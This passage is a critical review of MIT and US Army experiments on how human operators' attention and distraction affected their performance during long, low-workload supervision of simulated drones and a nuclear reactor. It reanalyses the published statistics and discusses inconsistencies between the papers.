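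Five of the 30 operators destroyed neither hostile target, and more than a third destroyed all of theirs. Hart sorted operators into three groups by destruction score and compared how the groups had spent their time.

| Destruction group | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 38% | 21% | 41% |
| Medium | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Low | 24% | 20% | 56% |

The groups fall in the order one would expect if distraction hurt performance, and the low group looked away for about 36 minutes longer than the high group. But Hart doesn't report a statistical test or the size of the groups. If the low group was the five operators who destroyed neither target, individuals varied so much that a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in five. The high and medium groups differed by only four points, and even the high group was distracted for more than an hour and a half.

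A hostile target could survive if no vehicle came across it, or if the operator mislabeled it, overlooked a later message about it, or didn't approve the attack in time. Hart doesn't report which of these happened to the five operators. All 27 people with a finding score found at least one target, since finding none would have given them a 4 and the worst score was 1.3.

Luck also affected the results. An operator whose hostile target crossed a vehicle's path early had more time to destroy it than an equally attentive operator whose target stayed out of sight.

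Operators made smaller errors more often. On average, they put 73 percent of the searches requested by the command center in the right place, and the least accurate person put 25 percent there. They answered 89 percent of the center's questions correctly, with a low of 33 percent. The overall score does not include these lapses.

### Why gamers did worse

Ten of the 30 volunteers counted as gamers, and they scored about half a point worse on destruction than non-gamers with the same utilization. Hart concludes that gamers are poorly suited to long, quiet missions because games have conditioned them to need constant stimulation.

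The label "gamer" fits this group only loosely, since seven of the ten played weekly, three played a few times a week, and nobody played every day. The effect is also small. If each missed hostile target lowers the score by about a point, half a point per person amounts to about five extra misses across all ten gamers. Gaming level did not predict the finding score, although impatience should have affected the long search at least as much as the brief task of approving an attack.

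*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* reports the opposite result from the ten-minute study, in which people with gaming experience cooperated more with the automation and performed better. Gaming may prepare people for fast missions and make them worse at slow ones, which would fit both results. But the four-hour result comes from only ten people, with a p-value of 0.038 obtained only after selection and no adjustment for other differences between gamers and non-gamers, such as sex or military experience. An air force would need much better evidence before using gaming experience to choose operators.

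### The ten-minute study at moderate workload

Volunteers in the ten-minute study also replanned more often than the software asked. Only the nine who later made up the guided group roughly followed the prompts, and even they couldn't keep to the slowest rate of one prompt every 120 seconds.

Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial to change the interval between prompts during 15-minute missions. When the interval started at 120 seconds, 21 of the 29 changed it, and the median setting at the end was 68.5 seconds. How often people replanned did not vary significantly with the starting interval (p = 0.466). Clare and colleagues suggest that boredom may be why people could not wait two minutes.

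Habit may also explain some of the constant replanning in the four-hour experiment. Hart's volunteers had all learned the task on the fast version and may have kept replanning at the pace they had practiced, whether or not they found the quiet uncomfortable.

In the ten-minute study, people who ignored the prompts and replanned at a rapid pace increased their workload and got worse results from the vehicles, but in the four-hour study, people who replanned more had better destruction scores. The difference in pace could account for this. When ten targets are moving and the mission lasts ten minutes, using the scheduling screen leaves less time for other tasks. An operator with four targets and four hours has plenty of time to replan, and can lose half an hour by waiting for a prompt.

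### Did low workload produce the best and worst results?

Hart compared the four-hour results with those of 31 people from the ten-minute study, using the missions with a prompt every 45 seconds because people had performed best in them. Utilization ranged from 30 to 70 percent in the ten-minute study and from 5 to 18 percent in the four-hour study. Hart rescaled the finding and destruction scores to run from 0 to 1. The four-hour operators had both the best and the worst scores on each measure.

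More than a third of the four-hour operators destroyed every hostile target, which nobody did in the ten-minute missions. Five others destroyed none, while the worst four people in the ten-minute missions destroyed one each. Hart infers that some people perform at their best under low workload and others at their worst, and that people can do as well with little work as with a moderate amount, or better.

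The number of targets alone can produce this pattern. There were at most two hostile targets in a four-hour mission and five in a ten-minute one. If operators in both studies had the same 60 percent chance of destroying each target, 36 percent would destroy both targets in a two-target mission and 16 percent would destroy neither. With five targets, only 8 percent would destroy them all and 1 percent would destroy none. The two-target figures nearly match the results of the four-hour experiment, where more than a third of operators destroyed all the targets and 17 percent destroyed none. The wider spread of scores is therefore not evidence that low workload affects some people differently from others.

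The comparison also doesn't show whether performance falls at the low-workload end of the inverted-U curve. The curve describes average performance, but Hart compares the extremes without testing the averages. Even a clear difference in averages would be hard to interpret, because the missions differed in length, vehicle speed and number of targets as well as workload. Some people took part in both studies, so they had extra practice by the time of the four-hour mission.

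The regressions within the four-hour experiment don't confirm the curve either, although they resemble its left side, with the least busy operators slowest to find and destroy targets. Operators chose how busy to be, and they got targets found and destroyed by adding searches and accepting schedules. Someone who did little of this would score badly even if the quiet had no effect on their alertness. To test the curve, researchers would need to give people the same mission and impose different amounts of work unrelated to finding targets. Hart's scheduling requests added far too little work for such a test.

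## The best performers and the case for periodic attention switching

The four-hour experiment's best-known finding is that several of the eight high scorers Hart examined had spent much of the session looking elsewhere. One of them argued about politics for about two hours and still came second. Hart concluded that distraction doesn't have to harm performance if the operator keeps turning back to the mission.

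### The eight top scorers

Hart ranked operators by an overall score from 0 to 8, where lower is better. The 27 operators with a score averaged 2.2, and the top eight were those who scored at least one standard deviation below that average.

| Rank | Score | Distracted | Directed | Divided | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 12% | 75% | 13% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 15% |
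| 3 | 0.31 | 23% | 51% | 26% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 43% | 31% | 26% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 35% | 56% | 9% | 13% |
| 6 | 0.51 | 70% | 21% | 9% | 12% |
| 7 | 0.51 | 69% | 17% | 15% | 9% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 36% | 41% | 23% | 17% |

The winner was the youngest participant, a 19-year-old student with no military experience who did not play video games. She gave the mission directed attention for about three hours and was distracted for only 29 minutes, in a room where hardly anyone spoke. She worked in the interface for about 36 minutes, although the mission required only about four.

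The operators in sixth and seventh place were each distracted for about two and three-quarter hours. The seventh-place operator was the only one of the eight to rate their own performance as excellent.

An operator could score well by paying attention at a small number of moments in the four hours. If the software counted each missed target as 1, as the published scores suggest, anyone who missed a hostile target would have had an overall score of at least 2. All eight top performers must therefore have destroyed every hostile target in their mission. More than a third of all operators did the same, so the top eight were mostly the quicker members of that group. Each operator had four targets to find and at most two to destroy, so paying attention at those moments was enough to be quick.

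### The runner-up and the political debate

The runner-up was a 28-year-old man with military experience. While he argued with one of the two women in his room, he turned back to his mission an average of 42 times an hour. Hart credits these returns for the man's result and calls them an effective way of dealing with boredom.

His absences must have been short. He was distracted for about 89 minutes in the whole session, so even if all of this fell within the two-hour debate, his roughly 84 absences averaged only about a minute each. Hart writes that the operator spent nearly 40 percent of the time talking with his back to the computer, but in Hart's own breakdown, none of the top eight spent more than 19 percent of the session (46 minutes) in conversation away from the screen. If only conversation took him away during the debate, his absences averaged about half a minute. The vehicles moved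 so slowly that very little could change in that time.

His opponent turned to her laptop when he went back to his screen, and she paid little attention to her mission during the debate. She did not make the top eight, but neither did 18 other operators with scores. Hart doesn't give her score, so it isn't clear how badly she did.

The third person in the room stayed out of the argument and came eighth. Hart writes in the text that this person kept herself alert by reading a book and that her divided attention was 36 percent. But Hart's table lists that figure as her distracted attention, which fits the coding rule that reading a book counts as distraction.

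The contrast between the two debaters is suggestive because they were in the same room, having the same argument. But the runner-up's opponent was probably less attentive overall and also returned to the task less often, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. To find out, researchers would need to compare operators who were away from the task for the same total time but in stretches of different lengths.

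### Why frequent returns could matter more than total attention

There is a good argument that the length of each absence matters more than total distraction. Operators respond promptly to events that occur while they are watching, but if an event occurs while they are away, they can't respond until they look back, which takes half the length of the absence on average. The average delay over all events is therefore the share of time spent distracted multiplied by half the length of an absence.

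This gives the following delays for a four-hour session, assuming that absences are equally long, events come at random times, and the operator notices any missed events immediately on returning.

| Total time distracted | Absences | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96 of 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| 40% | 3 of 32 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| 70% | 168 of 1 minute | 21 seconds |
| 20% | 1 of 48 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

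An operator who is distracted for 70 percent of the session, one minute at a time, responds much sooner on average than one who is distracted for only 20 percent of it in a single stretch. The simulation also suited periodic attention switching because its prompts kept blinking until the operator returned.

Frequently returning attention to a task works less well when an event can't wait. Even a one-minute absence would be far too long for a train driver approaching a curve. In *Designing for human attention*, Sharpe and Tyndall describe a driver in New York who went into a "daze" in 2013 and failed to slow down for a curve. The train derailed and four passengers died. Sharpe and Tyndall use the case to argue that perfect sustained attention is impossible, which is a reason to design systems that tolerate lapses.

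Hart also makes the stronger suggestion that distraction may have helped operators by keeping them alert. The calculation above does not support this, because for absences of a given length, more distraction always means a longer average delay. Distraction could help only if people watched better after looking away than they would have without a break. This is possible, since Mackworth found that a half-hour break restored people's ability to detect signals, but Hart did not measure how well operators noticed things just after they turned back.

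### Do the top scorers support the switching account?

The top eight performers were distracted for 41 percent of the session on average, compared with 44 percent for all 30 operators. (Hart's text gives 43 percent for the top eight in one place, but the individual figures average 41.) The total time operators spent distracted therefore seems to have made little difference to performance.

This average is misleading because the two operators at about 70 percent raise it. The other six were all less distracted than the average operator, with a mean of 31 percent. Hart concludes that most of the top performers had a high percentage of distraction, but this is true only if 35 percent counts as high in a group that averaged 44 percent. The most distracted operator in the experiment, at 79 percent, was not in the top eight.

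The groups are also too small to show that distraction made no difference. The 22 operators outside the top eight were distracted about 45 percent of the time on average, but individuals varied so widely that top scorers in general could be 20 points less distracted than others or somewhat more distracted. The groups differed more clearly in directed attention, which averaged 42 percent for the top eight and about 31 percent for everyone else, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Even within the top eight, more distracted operators tended to have worse scores, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but eight people are too few for that result to be reliable.

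Across all 30 operators, those who were more distracted created fewer extra search tasks (a correlation of -0.68) and did less unprompted replanning (-0.69). Some operators may have made up for long periods of distraction by often returning their attention to the task, but most seem not to have done so fully.

The switching account is weak mainly because Hart reports a rate of return for only one person, and only during the debate. Three of the top eight had below-average directed attention, and Hart attributes their success to effective switching without saying how often they switched. This is circular, because the only evidence that they switched effectively is their high scores. Raters noted the time of every change of activity in the videos, so they could have counted returns for all 30 operators and checked whether those who returned more often did better.

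Without those counts, we can't tell whether 42 returns an hour was unusual. The average operator replanned without a request about 48 times an hour. Some of these replans probably came in quick succession during a single look at the screen, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many operators returned to the screen often.

The runner-up is also a poor example of success despite distraction. He was less distracted than the average operator (37 percent versus 44) and gave the mission more directed attention (45 percent versus 34). He spent 15 percent of the session working in the interface, the same share as the winner, and operators who spent more time working in it generally found and destroyed targets sooner. He may have done well simply because he was busier and more attentive than most.

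The operators in sixth and seventh place would be better evidence, since they were distracted most of the time. Their utilization was close to average, at 12 and 9 percent, so unusual activity doesn't explain their scores. They may have returned to the task often, or they may have been lucky, since the hidden targets didn't move the same way in every mission. Activity also doesn't easily explain the fourth-placed operator's score, since that operator's utilization was only 7 percent.

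Finally, Hart chose the explanation after seeing who had scored well. An attentive top scorer could be said to have succeeded through focus and a distracted one through switching, so the explanation would have fitted any mix of attention among the top eight. Evidence that poor scorers returned to the task less often could have supported it, but Hart reports none beyond the description of the runner-up's opponent.

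### How close the runner-up came

Mastracchio and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2013 paper that the second-best participant was "only 1% worse than the top performer". This fits Hart's scores of 0.28 and 0.23, which differ by 0.6 percent of the eight-point scale, or 1 percent when rounded.

Dividing score differences by the whole scale makes most of them look small. By this method, the sixth-place operator, who was distracted for 70 percent of the session, was 3.5 percent worse than the winner. The average operator was only 25 percent worse, although a score of 2.2, the average, would usually mean missing a hostile target. The runner-up's score was 0.05 points, or 22 percent, higher than the winner's. That gap was about a seventh of the difference between first and eighth place.

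Time is a more useful measure. If the whole difference came from finding targets, the runner-up took longer to find each one, by about 5 percent of the time that target was available. The delay would be 12 minutes for a target available all session and 3 minutes for one that appeared with an hour left. It would be smaller if the difference came from destroying targets, which counted double.

When vehicles move so slowly, a difference of a few minutes could easily be luck. The experiment therefore can't show that the winner was better than the runner-up, and they probably did about equally well. The exact ranking of the top few operators, which much of the discussion has focused on, is also largely a matter of chance.

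### Conflicting figures for the runner-up's attention

Publications about the experiment disagree on how distracted the runner-up was.

| Source | Winner: distracted | Runner-up: directed | Runner-up: distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | 12% | 45% | 37% |
| Mkrtchyan and colleagues | 10% | 37% | 45% |
| Mastracchio and colleagues (abstract) | no figure | no figure | "almost one-third" |

Mkrtchyan and colleagues, who based a later experiment on the runner-up's behavior, agree with Hart on 18 percent for his divided attention but swap Hart's figures for directed and distracted attention, probably by mistake. Hart gives the runner-up's directed attention as 45 percent in both the text and the table, and this fits Hart's averages for the top eight (42 percent directed and 41 percent distracted). With the runner-up's figures swapped, those averages would be 41 and 42.

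Mkrtchyan and colleagues call it surprising that someone distracted 45 percent of the time performed nearly as well as the winner. The correct figure is 37 percent, which means he was more attentive than the average operator. The mistake makes him look like a better example of performing well despite distraction than he was.

The "almost one-third" in the 2013 abstract is lower than either figure. Researchers are unlikely to have recoded all the videos with a stricter definition of distraction, because the abstract's figure for participants overall, almost half the time, is in line with Hart's 44 percent.

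Mastracchio and colleagues add that four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. In Hart's table, only three were (those in second, fourth and fifth place). The 2013 paper may rank operators slightly differently, since the count would be four if the sixth-placed operator replaced the third-placed one, who was distracted for 23 percent of the session.

A different ranking would not remove the whole inconsistency. If the runner-up was distracted for "almost one-third" of the time, the other four in the top five, including the winner, must have been distracted for more than a third. That contradicts both published figures for the winner, 12 and 10 percent. Either "almost one-third" is too low for the runner-up, or "four of the five" is too high a count of those distracted for more than a third of the time.

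### From tolerable distraction to helpful distraction

MIT News reported in November 2012 that operators "were less bored, and performed better, with a little distraction". Another site republished the story under the headline *Study shows distractions may alleviate boredom and improve drone operators' performance* (Chu, 2012).

The experiment could not show this because Hart neither measured boredom nor assigned some operators to be distracted and others to concentrate. The associations Hart found between attention and scores mostly point the other way. Mkrtchyan and colleagues, from the same laboratory, describe Hart's results more cautiously. They report that less vigilant operators did worse, but that distraction was not necessarily harmful if operators managed it well.

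Cummings, who led the laboratory, told MIT News that the question was whether people can "pay attention enough, at the right time". Cummings also suggested that occasional busywork or distractions may be good for productivity, but the evidence for the two differs. Extra work in the interface was associated with finding targets sooner, whereas distraction was associated with doing less of that work.

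The article also gives a distraction figure of 30 percent for "the next-best performers", in the plural. This is the average for second and third place in Hart's table (37 and 23 percent), so the figure may come from there.

According to MIT News, participants in the same experiment completed a personality survey, and conscientiousness was common among the top performers. Hart's thesis does not mention a survey and recommends adding a psychological profile if anyone repeats the experiment. The researchers may have surveyed participants afterwards, or the article may have mixed in material from the laboratory's next experiment, which did include one.

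### Later tests of switching, second tasks and changing workload

Researchers at MIT later built a computer model of the runner-up's strategy, which Mkrtchyan calls cyclical attention switching in *Modeling operator performance in low task load supervisory domains*. Mkrtchyan and colleagues also played sound alerts to prompt operators to switch, but the alerts had no significant effect on performance.

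The US Army tested whether a second task would keep people alert during a long drone mission. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (2020), Kelley, Hayes and colleagues had 22 soldiers watch a map for four hours, with a 15-minute break in the middle, and press a key when a symbol changed or a threat appeared. Events came four times a minute in one half of the session and 19 times a minute in the other. In the slower half, accuracy fell from about 92 percent in the first 15 minutes to 88 percent in the next 15, then to roughly 80 percent, where it stayed.

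The soldiers returned for a second session on another day. Some also steered a drone's camera to keep it on a target, some first wore a visor with a bright blue-green light for five minutes, and the rest did the task unaided, as before. In the slower condition, accuracy seemed to change differently over time in the three groups (p = 0.025), but no follow-up comparison was significant after correction for multiple testing. The camera group's accuracy declined much like the unaided group's, then improved in the last 15 minutes.

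Kelley and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive because COVID-19 delays left them with two groups of five soldiers and one of ten. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about the runner-up's strategy. People who steer a camera continuously have to divide their attention, whereas he left his mission and came back to it. Looking away was also much riskier in the Army task, where a soldier who turned away for a minute could miss about four events, even in the slower condition. Kelley and colleagues suggest having operators switch tasks at set intervals, but they did not test this.

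Varying the work may also keep operators engaged. Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues compared constant workload with gradual and sudden increases in a simulated drone command task, and people responded faster and more accurately when the workload changed. They were handling several tasks at once and had no long idle periods, so the benefit may not carry over to a quiet four-hour watch. The benefit also came from changes in the work itself, so it doesn't show that looking away from the work would help.

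## A second four-hour experiment with sound alerts

The runner-up in Hart's experiment may have done well because he kept turning back to his mission, so a sound that reminds other operators to do the same might help them too. Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested this with nine MIT students. Each supervised four vehicles in OPS-USERS for four hours on each of two days, once with chimes and once without. The chimes had no significant effect on the students' scores or attention. But the students were distracted only about 12 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for Hart's volunteers, so most of them needed little reminding.

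### How the chimes worked

Each alert sounded like a doorbell, with four chimes in two pairs, and lasted about three seconds. All operators had to wear wireless headphones, so they could hear the alerts anywhere in the room. According to a later account, there were 67 alerts in 240 minutes, an average of about one every three and a half minutes. A formula set their timing in advance, so that their frequency rose and fell in a wave-like pattern.

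Mkrtchyan and colleagues modeled this pattern, in which the rate of alerts rose and fell, on the runner-up, whose strategy they call cyclical. Hart's description of the debate supports that word only in the sense that the man went back and forth between the argument and the screen, which he could have done at a steady pace. Hart gives the man's average rate of return, 42 times an hour, but doesn't say that the rate varied.

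The alerts also sounded less than half as often as he returned, at about 17 an hour. An operator who looked back only when one sounded would still have kept most absences to a few minutes, which is short in such a slow mission.

The chimes were not tied to events in the mission. One might sound just after a vehicle had found a target, or after half an hour in which nothing had happened. The experiment tested only reminders to return to the mission, since no sound prompted operators to look away. It therefore could not show whether alternating between the mission and something else is better than watching continuously.

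### The students and their mission

The participants were seven men and two women, all undergraduate or graduate students aged 18 to 24. As in the earlier experiment, they sat three to a room, but each ran a separate mission. They could talk, eat, read, and use laptops and phones, though not for calls. Each also had a spare monitor. The mission had six targets, three of them hostile, compared with four targets, at most two of them hostile, in the earlier experiment.

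The researchers again scored how quickly and completely operators found targets and destroyed hostile ones, but this time a higher score was better. They gave some students the alerts in the first day's session and others in the second day's.

### What the alerts changed

Scores were somewhat lower with the alerts than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. With nine people, the test was likely to detect only a large effect, about as big as the ordinary variation in how much a person's score changes between sessions.

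The participants' high scores made any benefit from the alerts even harder to find. Mkrtchyan's 2011 thesis, an earlier account of the experiment, describes the participants as "exceptional performers" because most scored very highly. An operator who already finds and destroys nearly everything quickly has little room to improve. The result is therefore poor evidence about how alerts would affect people who are struggling.

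The student operators spent 14.6 percent of the session, or about 35 minutes, working in the interface, although the mission required only 2.1 percent, or about 5 minutes. Hart's volunteers had also done much more work than required, but the students' extra work took about seven minutes longer. The alerts made no significant difference to how much work the students did.

Some students said the alerts confused them. They had already been using the interface for some time when a chime sounded, and did not understand why it was prompting them to pay attention. Mkrtchyan and colleagues also asked participants to rate how useful the alerts were, but did not report the ratings.

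The shares of directed, divided and distracted attention were nearly the same with and without alerts. However, alerts could help operators respond sooner without changing these shares, by breaking a half-hour absence into many short ones. How often operators looked back and how long they stayed away would therefore have been better measures of whether the alerts worked. The researchers did check whether each operator watched more during periods of frequent alerts, and found this in only one of the nine.

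### Less watching in the second session

Practice had a clearer effect than the chimes. Two researchers coded all 18 recordings (72 hours of video) and found that directed attention was lower in the second session. They report averages for the second session and for both sessions combined, so the first session's averages can be calculated.

| Attention state | First session (implied) | Second session | Both sessions |
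|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | 70% | 58% | 64% |
| Divided | 21% | 27% | 24% |
| Distracted | 9% | 15% | 12% |

Students spent about 29 fewer minutes in directed attention to the mission on the second day, and about half of that time went to distraction. Several had concluded after the first session that they didn't need to watch as much, and they seem to have been right, since their scores did not differ significantly between the two days.

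A drop of this size could also distort the comparison between sessions with and without alerts, because nine people can't split evenly between two orders. If five students had the alerts first and four had them second, practice alone would make directed attention about one percentage point higher with alerts. If everyone in a room had the same order, the split would be six to three, and the distortion would be four points in either direction. Mkrtchyan and colleagues don't report the split. Even a small distortion could matter here, because the differences they were looking for were also small.

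### Why distraction was 12 percent instead of 44

The average student was distracted for about 29 minutes per session, the same as the winner of Hart's experiment. Hart's volunteers averaged 106 minutes. Because Hart's volunteers did only one session, it is fairer to compare them with the students in their first session, when the students were distracted for about 22 minutes.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with so few students. Nine people drawn at random from a population like Hart's would usually average between about 31 and 57 percent. People in the same room influence each other, which widens that range, but 12 percent would still be surprising.

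Part of the gap is probably because the later raters used a narrower rule, which counted people as distracted only if they were not in a position to see the interface. Phone use, reading, homework and browsing made up 29 of the 44 percentage points of distraction in Hart's experiment. If all of these activities had happened in view of the mission screen, they would have counted as divided attention under the later rule.

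| Group and coding rule | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart's volunteers, as coded | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| Hart's volunteers, with all such activities counted as divided | 34% | 51% | 15% |
| The nine students, as coded | 64% | 24% | 12% |

The middle row is an extreme case, because some of Hart's volunteers were using laptops or facing away from the screen, and both rules would count them as distracted. But it shows that the rule change could account for most of the gap in distraction.

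It can't explain why directed attention was 30 points higher among the students. The coding may have differed here too, but even if every yawn, fidget and snack in Hart's experiment had counted as directed attention, the volunteers would have reached only 51 percent. The students must have spent more time simply watching or using the interface.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues think the students were unusually able to keep their attention on the task, noting that most scored low on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom. Their explanation is reasonable, but Hart's volunteers did not fill in the questionnaire, so there is no way to check whether they were more prone to boredom. Hart's volunteers also differed from the students in other ways, as they were up to 32 years old and 43 percent had military experience. Military experience is unlikely to have made them inattentive, since six of Hart's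 eight top scorers had it.

The students also had more to gain. They received $400 for two sessions, or $200 each, compared with $125 in the earlier experiment. This payment did not depend on performance, so it may have increased their goodwill more than their effort. The $250 gift card for the best performer was a more direct incentive. If all the students were equally good, each had a one in nine chance of winning it, compared with one in 39 before. The better odds could matter if participants knew how few rivals they had.

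Headphones may have discouraged conversation and made the simulation's message tone easier to hear. However, conversations away from the screen took up only 9 percent of the session in Hart's experiment. Even if headphones had prevented all those conversations and people had watched their missions instead, directed attention would still have been far below the students' level.

The two extra targets for operators to find and follow explain even less, because required utilization rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 percent, or by about half a minute over four hours.

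Participants in both experiments knew that researchers were filming them, so filming alone can't explain the difference. But each student had their own webcam, which may have made them feel more closely watched. The students had also answered questions about boredom before they started, which may have suggested what the researchers were looking for. People who feel watched may try harder at first and then relax, which would fit the decline in directed attention on the second day just as well as practice does.

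Finally, the simulation was newer to the students, who began with a tutorial and a practice session, whereas Hart's volunteers had also practiced on the fast version. This may have made the students watch more, but it can't be the main reason, because their directed attention was still 58 percent after four hours.

Too many things changed at once to say how much each contributed. The coding rule is the best explanation for much of the gap in distraction, while the choice of participants and the better odds of a prize are more plausible reasons for the extra directed attention. Because the two groups differed so much on nearly the same task, neither 12 nor 44 percent is a good estimate of how distracted drone operators in general would be.

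### Did alerts help the most distracted operator?

Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest in their abstract that alerts can help operators who spend much of a session distracted. The evidence comes from one man, the only participant who watched significantly more when the alerts were frequent. He gave the mission less directed attention than anyone else in the sessions with alerts. He spent 40 percent of his time in directed attention, 29 percent in divided attention and 31 percent distracted.

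The researchers note that his attention resembled that of the runner-up on whom they had modeled the alerts. The runner-up's correct figures, 45 percent directed attention and 37 percent distracted, make the resemblance even closer.

His scores are a weaker part of the argument. He scored lower with the alerts than without them, but Mkrtchyan and colleagues conclude that the alerts improved his performance relative to the group's average, because he scored above that average with them and below it without them.

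Both statements can be true only if the group's average fell by more than his own score did. For example, if the average fell from 1.8 to 1.5 while his score fell from 1.7 to 1.6, he would have moved from below average to above it despite getting slightly worse. At best, this suggests that the alerts harmed him less than they harmed others. It doesn't show that he did better with alerts than he would have without them.

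Even that reading is uncertain, because he did the session with alerts first. Practice may have raised his score on the second day, so the alerts may not explain his lower score on the first. Data from one person who did each session once can't separate the two effects.

The link between his attention and the alert schedule is more interesting, because it is what one would expect if he was responding to the chimes. But the researchers looked for this link in nine people, and even if the alerts affected nobody, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one significant positive correlation. The true chance is probably higher, because attention tends to drift slowly over a session, and two slowly changing quantities often rise and fall together by accident. His session without alerts could serve as a check, since any correlation with the same schedule there would be a coincidence.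 Mkrtchyan and colleagues plot his attention in both sessions but do not report the correlation for the one without alerts.

Elsewhere in the paper they say, more cautiously, that they could not confirm any positive effect of the alerts. In the thesis abstract, Mkrtchyan concludes only that alerts are not useful for people who already have no difficulty sustaining attention. The thesis proposes another experiment with a more diverse group, and the paper proposes one with people chosen because they find it hard to sustain attention. The paper's proposed experiment would directly test the suggestion about distracted operators if enough of them took part and half of them had the alerts first.

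### The extension to 24 participants

A later account reports results for 24 participants. The alerts had no statistically significant effects, though the effect on area searched came closest (p = 0.052). Operators found no more targets with alerts than without.

The p-value is so close to 0.05 that the result is not a clear failure. An effect on searching is also plausible, since an operator who looks back at the map may notice a neglected area and send a vehicle there. But researchers in these experiments measure many things, including utilization, attention and several kinds of performance, so one result can easily come close to significance by chance.

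More searching is useful in this mission only if it leads to more targets. It might not if the vehicles would have found those targets anyway, or if the extra area contained none. A small benefit is hard to detect with six targets, because most operators may find nearly all of them with or without help.

If all 24 participants again completed both sessions, the comparison had a good chance of detecting an effect a little over half as large as the usual variation in how people's scores change between sessions, which is considerably better than with nine participants. A large benefit for the average operator is therefore unlikely, but a small one, or one limited to distractible people, remains possible.

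### Other ways to regain an operator's attention

In a later Army experiment on helping drone and robot supervisors, Kelley and colleagues tested a second task and a bright light, but found too little evidence to support either. In reviewing methods that had shown promise, they also mention vigilance training and automated support for the operator, but not reminders on a fixed schedule. They warn that operators tend not to use the light sources already in their stations because they find them uncomfortable, a warning that applies to chimes as well.

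Reminders may also need to start early. In the Army results, performance had leveled off by 45 minutes, so a reminder that came only in the later hours would miss the decline. The timing may differ in a mission with far fewer events.

In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) varied how many robots novice supervisors had to oversee and whether the interface displayed warnings about the robots. The warnings indicated that something needed attention, whereas an MIT chime sounded whether or not anything did. People were more likely to look at alerts when the interface showed them explicitly. Task difficulty also influenced how willing people were to let the robots act on their own.

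Warnings of this kind avoid the confusion that the MIT students described, but they work only for problems the software can detect. A drone supervisor is there partly to notice the problems it misses. Reminders to check the screen could help with those problems if they reached only the people who needed them.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest basing the timing of alerts on how operators interact with the system or on what is happening in the mission. For instance, an alert might sound only after an operator had not touched the interface for several minutes. That would have spared the students who heard chimes while they were working. It would still disturb someone who was watching closely without clicking, because the software does not record watching. A camera could help by detecting whether the operator was facing the screen, but it would miss someone who faced the screen while thinking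 about something else.

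## Two experiments in which an emergency followed hours of monitoring

The volunteers in the four-hour drone missions never faced an emergency, and they could handle most requests in seconds. But operators also monitor systems through quiet hours in case something suddenly goes wrong, and the same MIT laboratory ran two experiments on how people cope when it does. Volunteers monitored a simulated nuclear reactor in one and a simulated missile defense system in the other. As in the drone missions, they had a long, quiet watch and researchers coded their attention, but then they had to do a difficult, urgent task.

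The reactor experiment is also the only one of these MIT experiments in which researchers banned distractions for some volunteers and allowed them for others. The volunteers under the ban did better, though probably not because it kept their eyes on the screen.

### The reactor experiment

In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu (2012) tested 36 people aged 18 to 29 with no experience of nuclear power plants. The participants sat three to a room for four hours. Each monitored a separate reactor and had a different fault to deal with, so neighbors couldn't help each other.

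The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored the work because future control rooms will probably rely more on automation. In November 2010, Betz and Lucibella reported in the American Physical Society's newsletter that the agency did not consider boredom a problem at existing plants and called the research exploratory. They also reported that the laboratory planned to test video games to keep operators engaged. Some distraction therefore seemed a possible remedy before the experiment began.

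The volunteers had a little routine work. A simulated supervisor sent them a question every 20 minutes, and every 30 minutes they copied readings from the main display to a second screen. Over four hours, they had about a dozen questions and eight rounds of readings, so they received prompts from the system about as often as most of Hart's volunteers did. They also rated their boredom, workload and fatigue every half hour, but Thornburg and colleagues don't report the ratings.

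The alarm came after 1.5, 2.5, or 3.5 hours. The operator then had to find the right procedure in a binder and follow it, clicking on valves to open and close them and on pumps to switch them. The researchers designed each procedure to take about 20 minutes. Everyone received $200, and the best performer could win a further $250.

Half of the volunteers worked in a "sterile" condition, in which they could do only things related to the task. The idea comes from the "sterile cockpit" rule, which the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced in 1981 after distracted crews had accidents. The other half could use the internet, phones and laptops, or read books.

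The researchers, unlike Hart, decided who had access to distractions, so a difference between the two conditions is much better evidence that the rule itself affected performance.

### How much the ban helped

When distractions were banned, 14 of 18 people cleared the alarm before the session ended, compared with 8 of 18 when distractions were allowed. The counts below for the smaller groups come from percentages, which Thornburg and colleagues give for most of those groups.

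| Alarm after | Time left to clear it | Distractions banned | Distractions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 3 hours 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

The success rate was higher with the ban at every onset time (how long the operator had been monitoring when the emergency began). Overall, the ban raised the success rate by 33 percentage points, which would be a large benefit in a real control room.

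The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak. The reported p-value is 0.046, and it would have been about 0.10 if one of the 14 successful people had failed. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for groups this small, gives about 0.09 for the original counts. The true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 60 points.

People who shared a room may also have influenced each other. Thornburg and colleagues don't say whether everyone in a room had the same rules. If they did, the comparison is between six rooms with the ban and six without, and one talkative or unusually diligent room could have noticeably affected the result.

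Successful operators took an average of 41 minutes with the ban and 68 minutes without it (p = 0.059), but these averages are hard to compare. More of the successful operators without the ban came from the group with the earliest alarm, who had time to be slow and still succeed, which makes the gap look larger. The averages also leave out operators who never finished, and there were more of those without the ban, which makes the gap look smaller.

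### Why the ban may have helped

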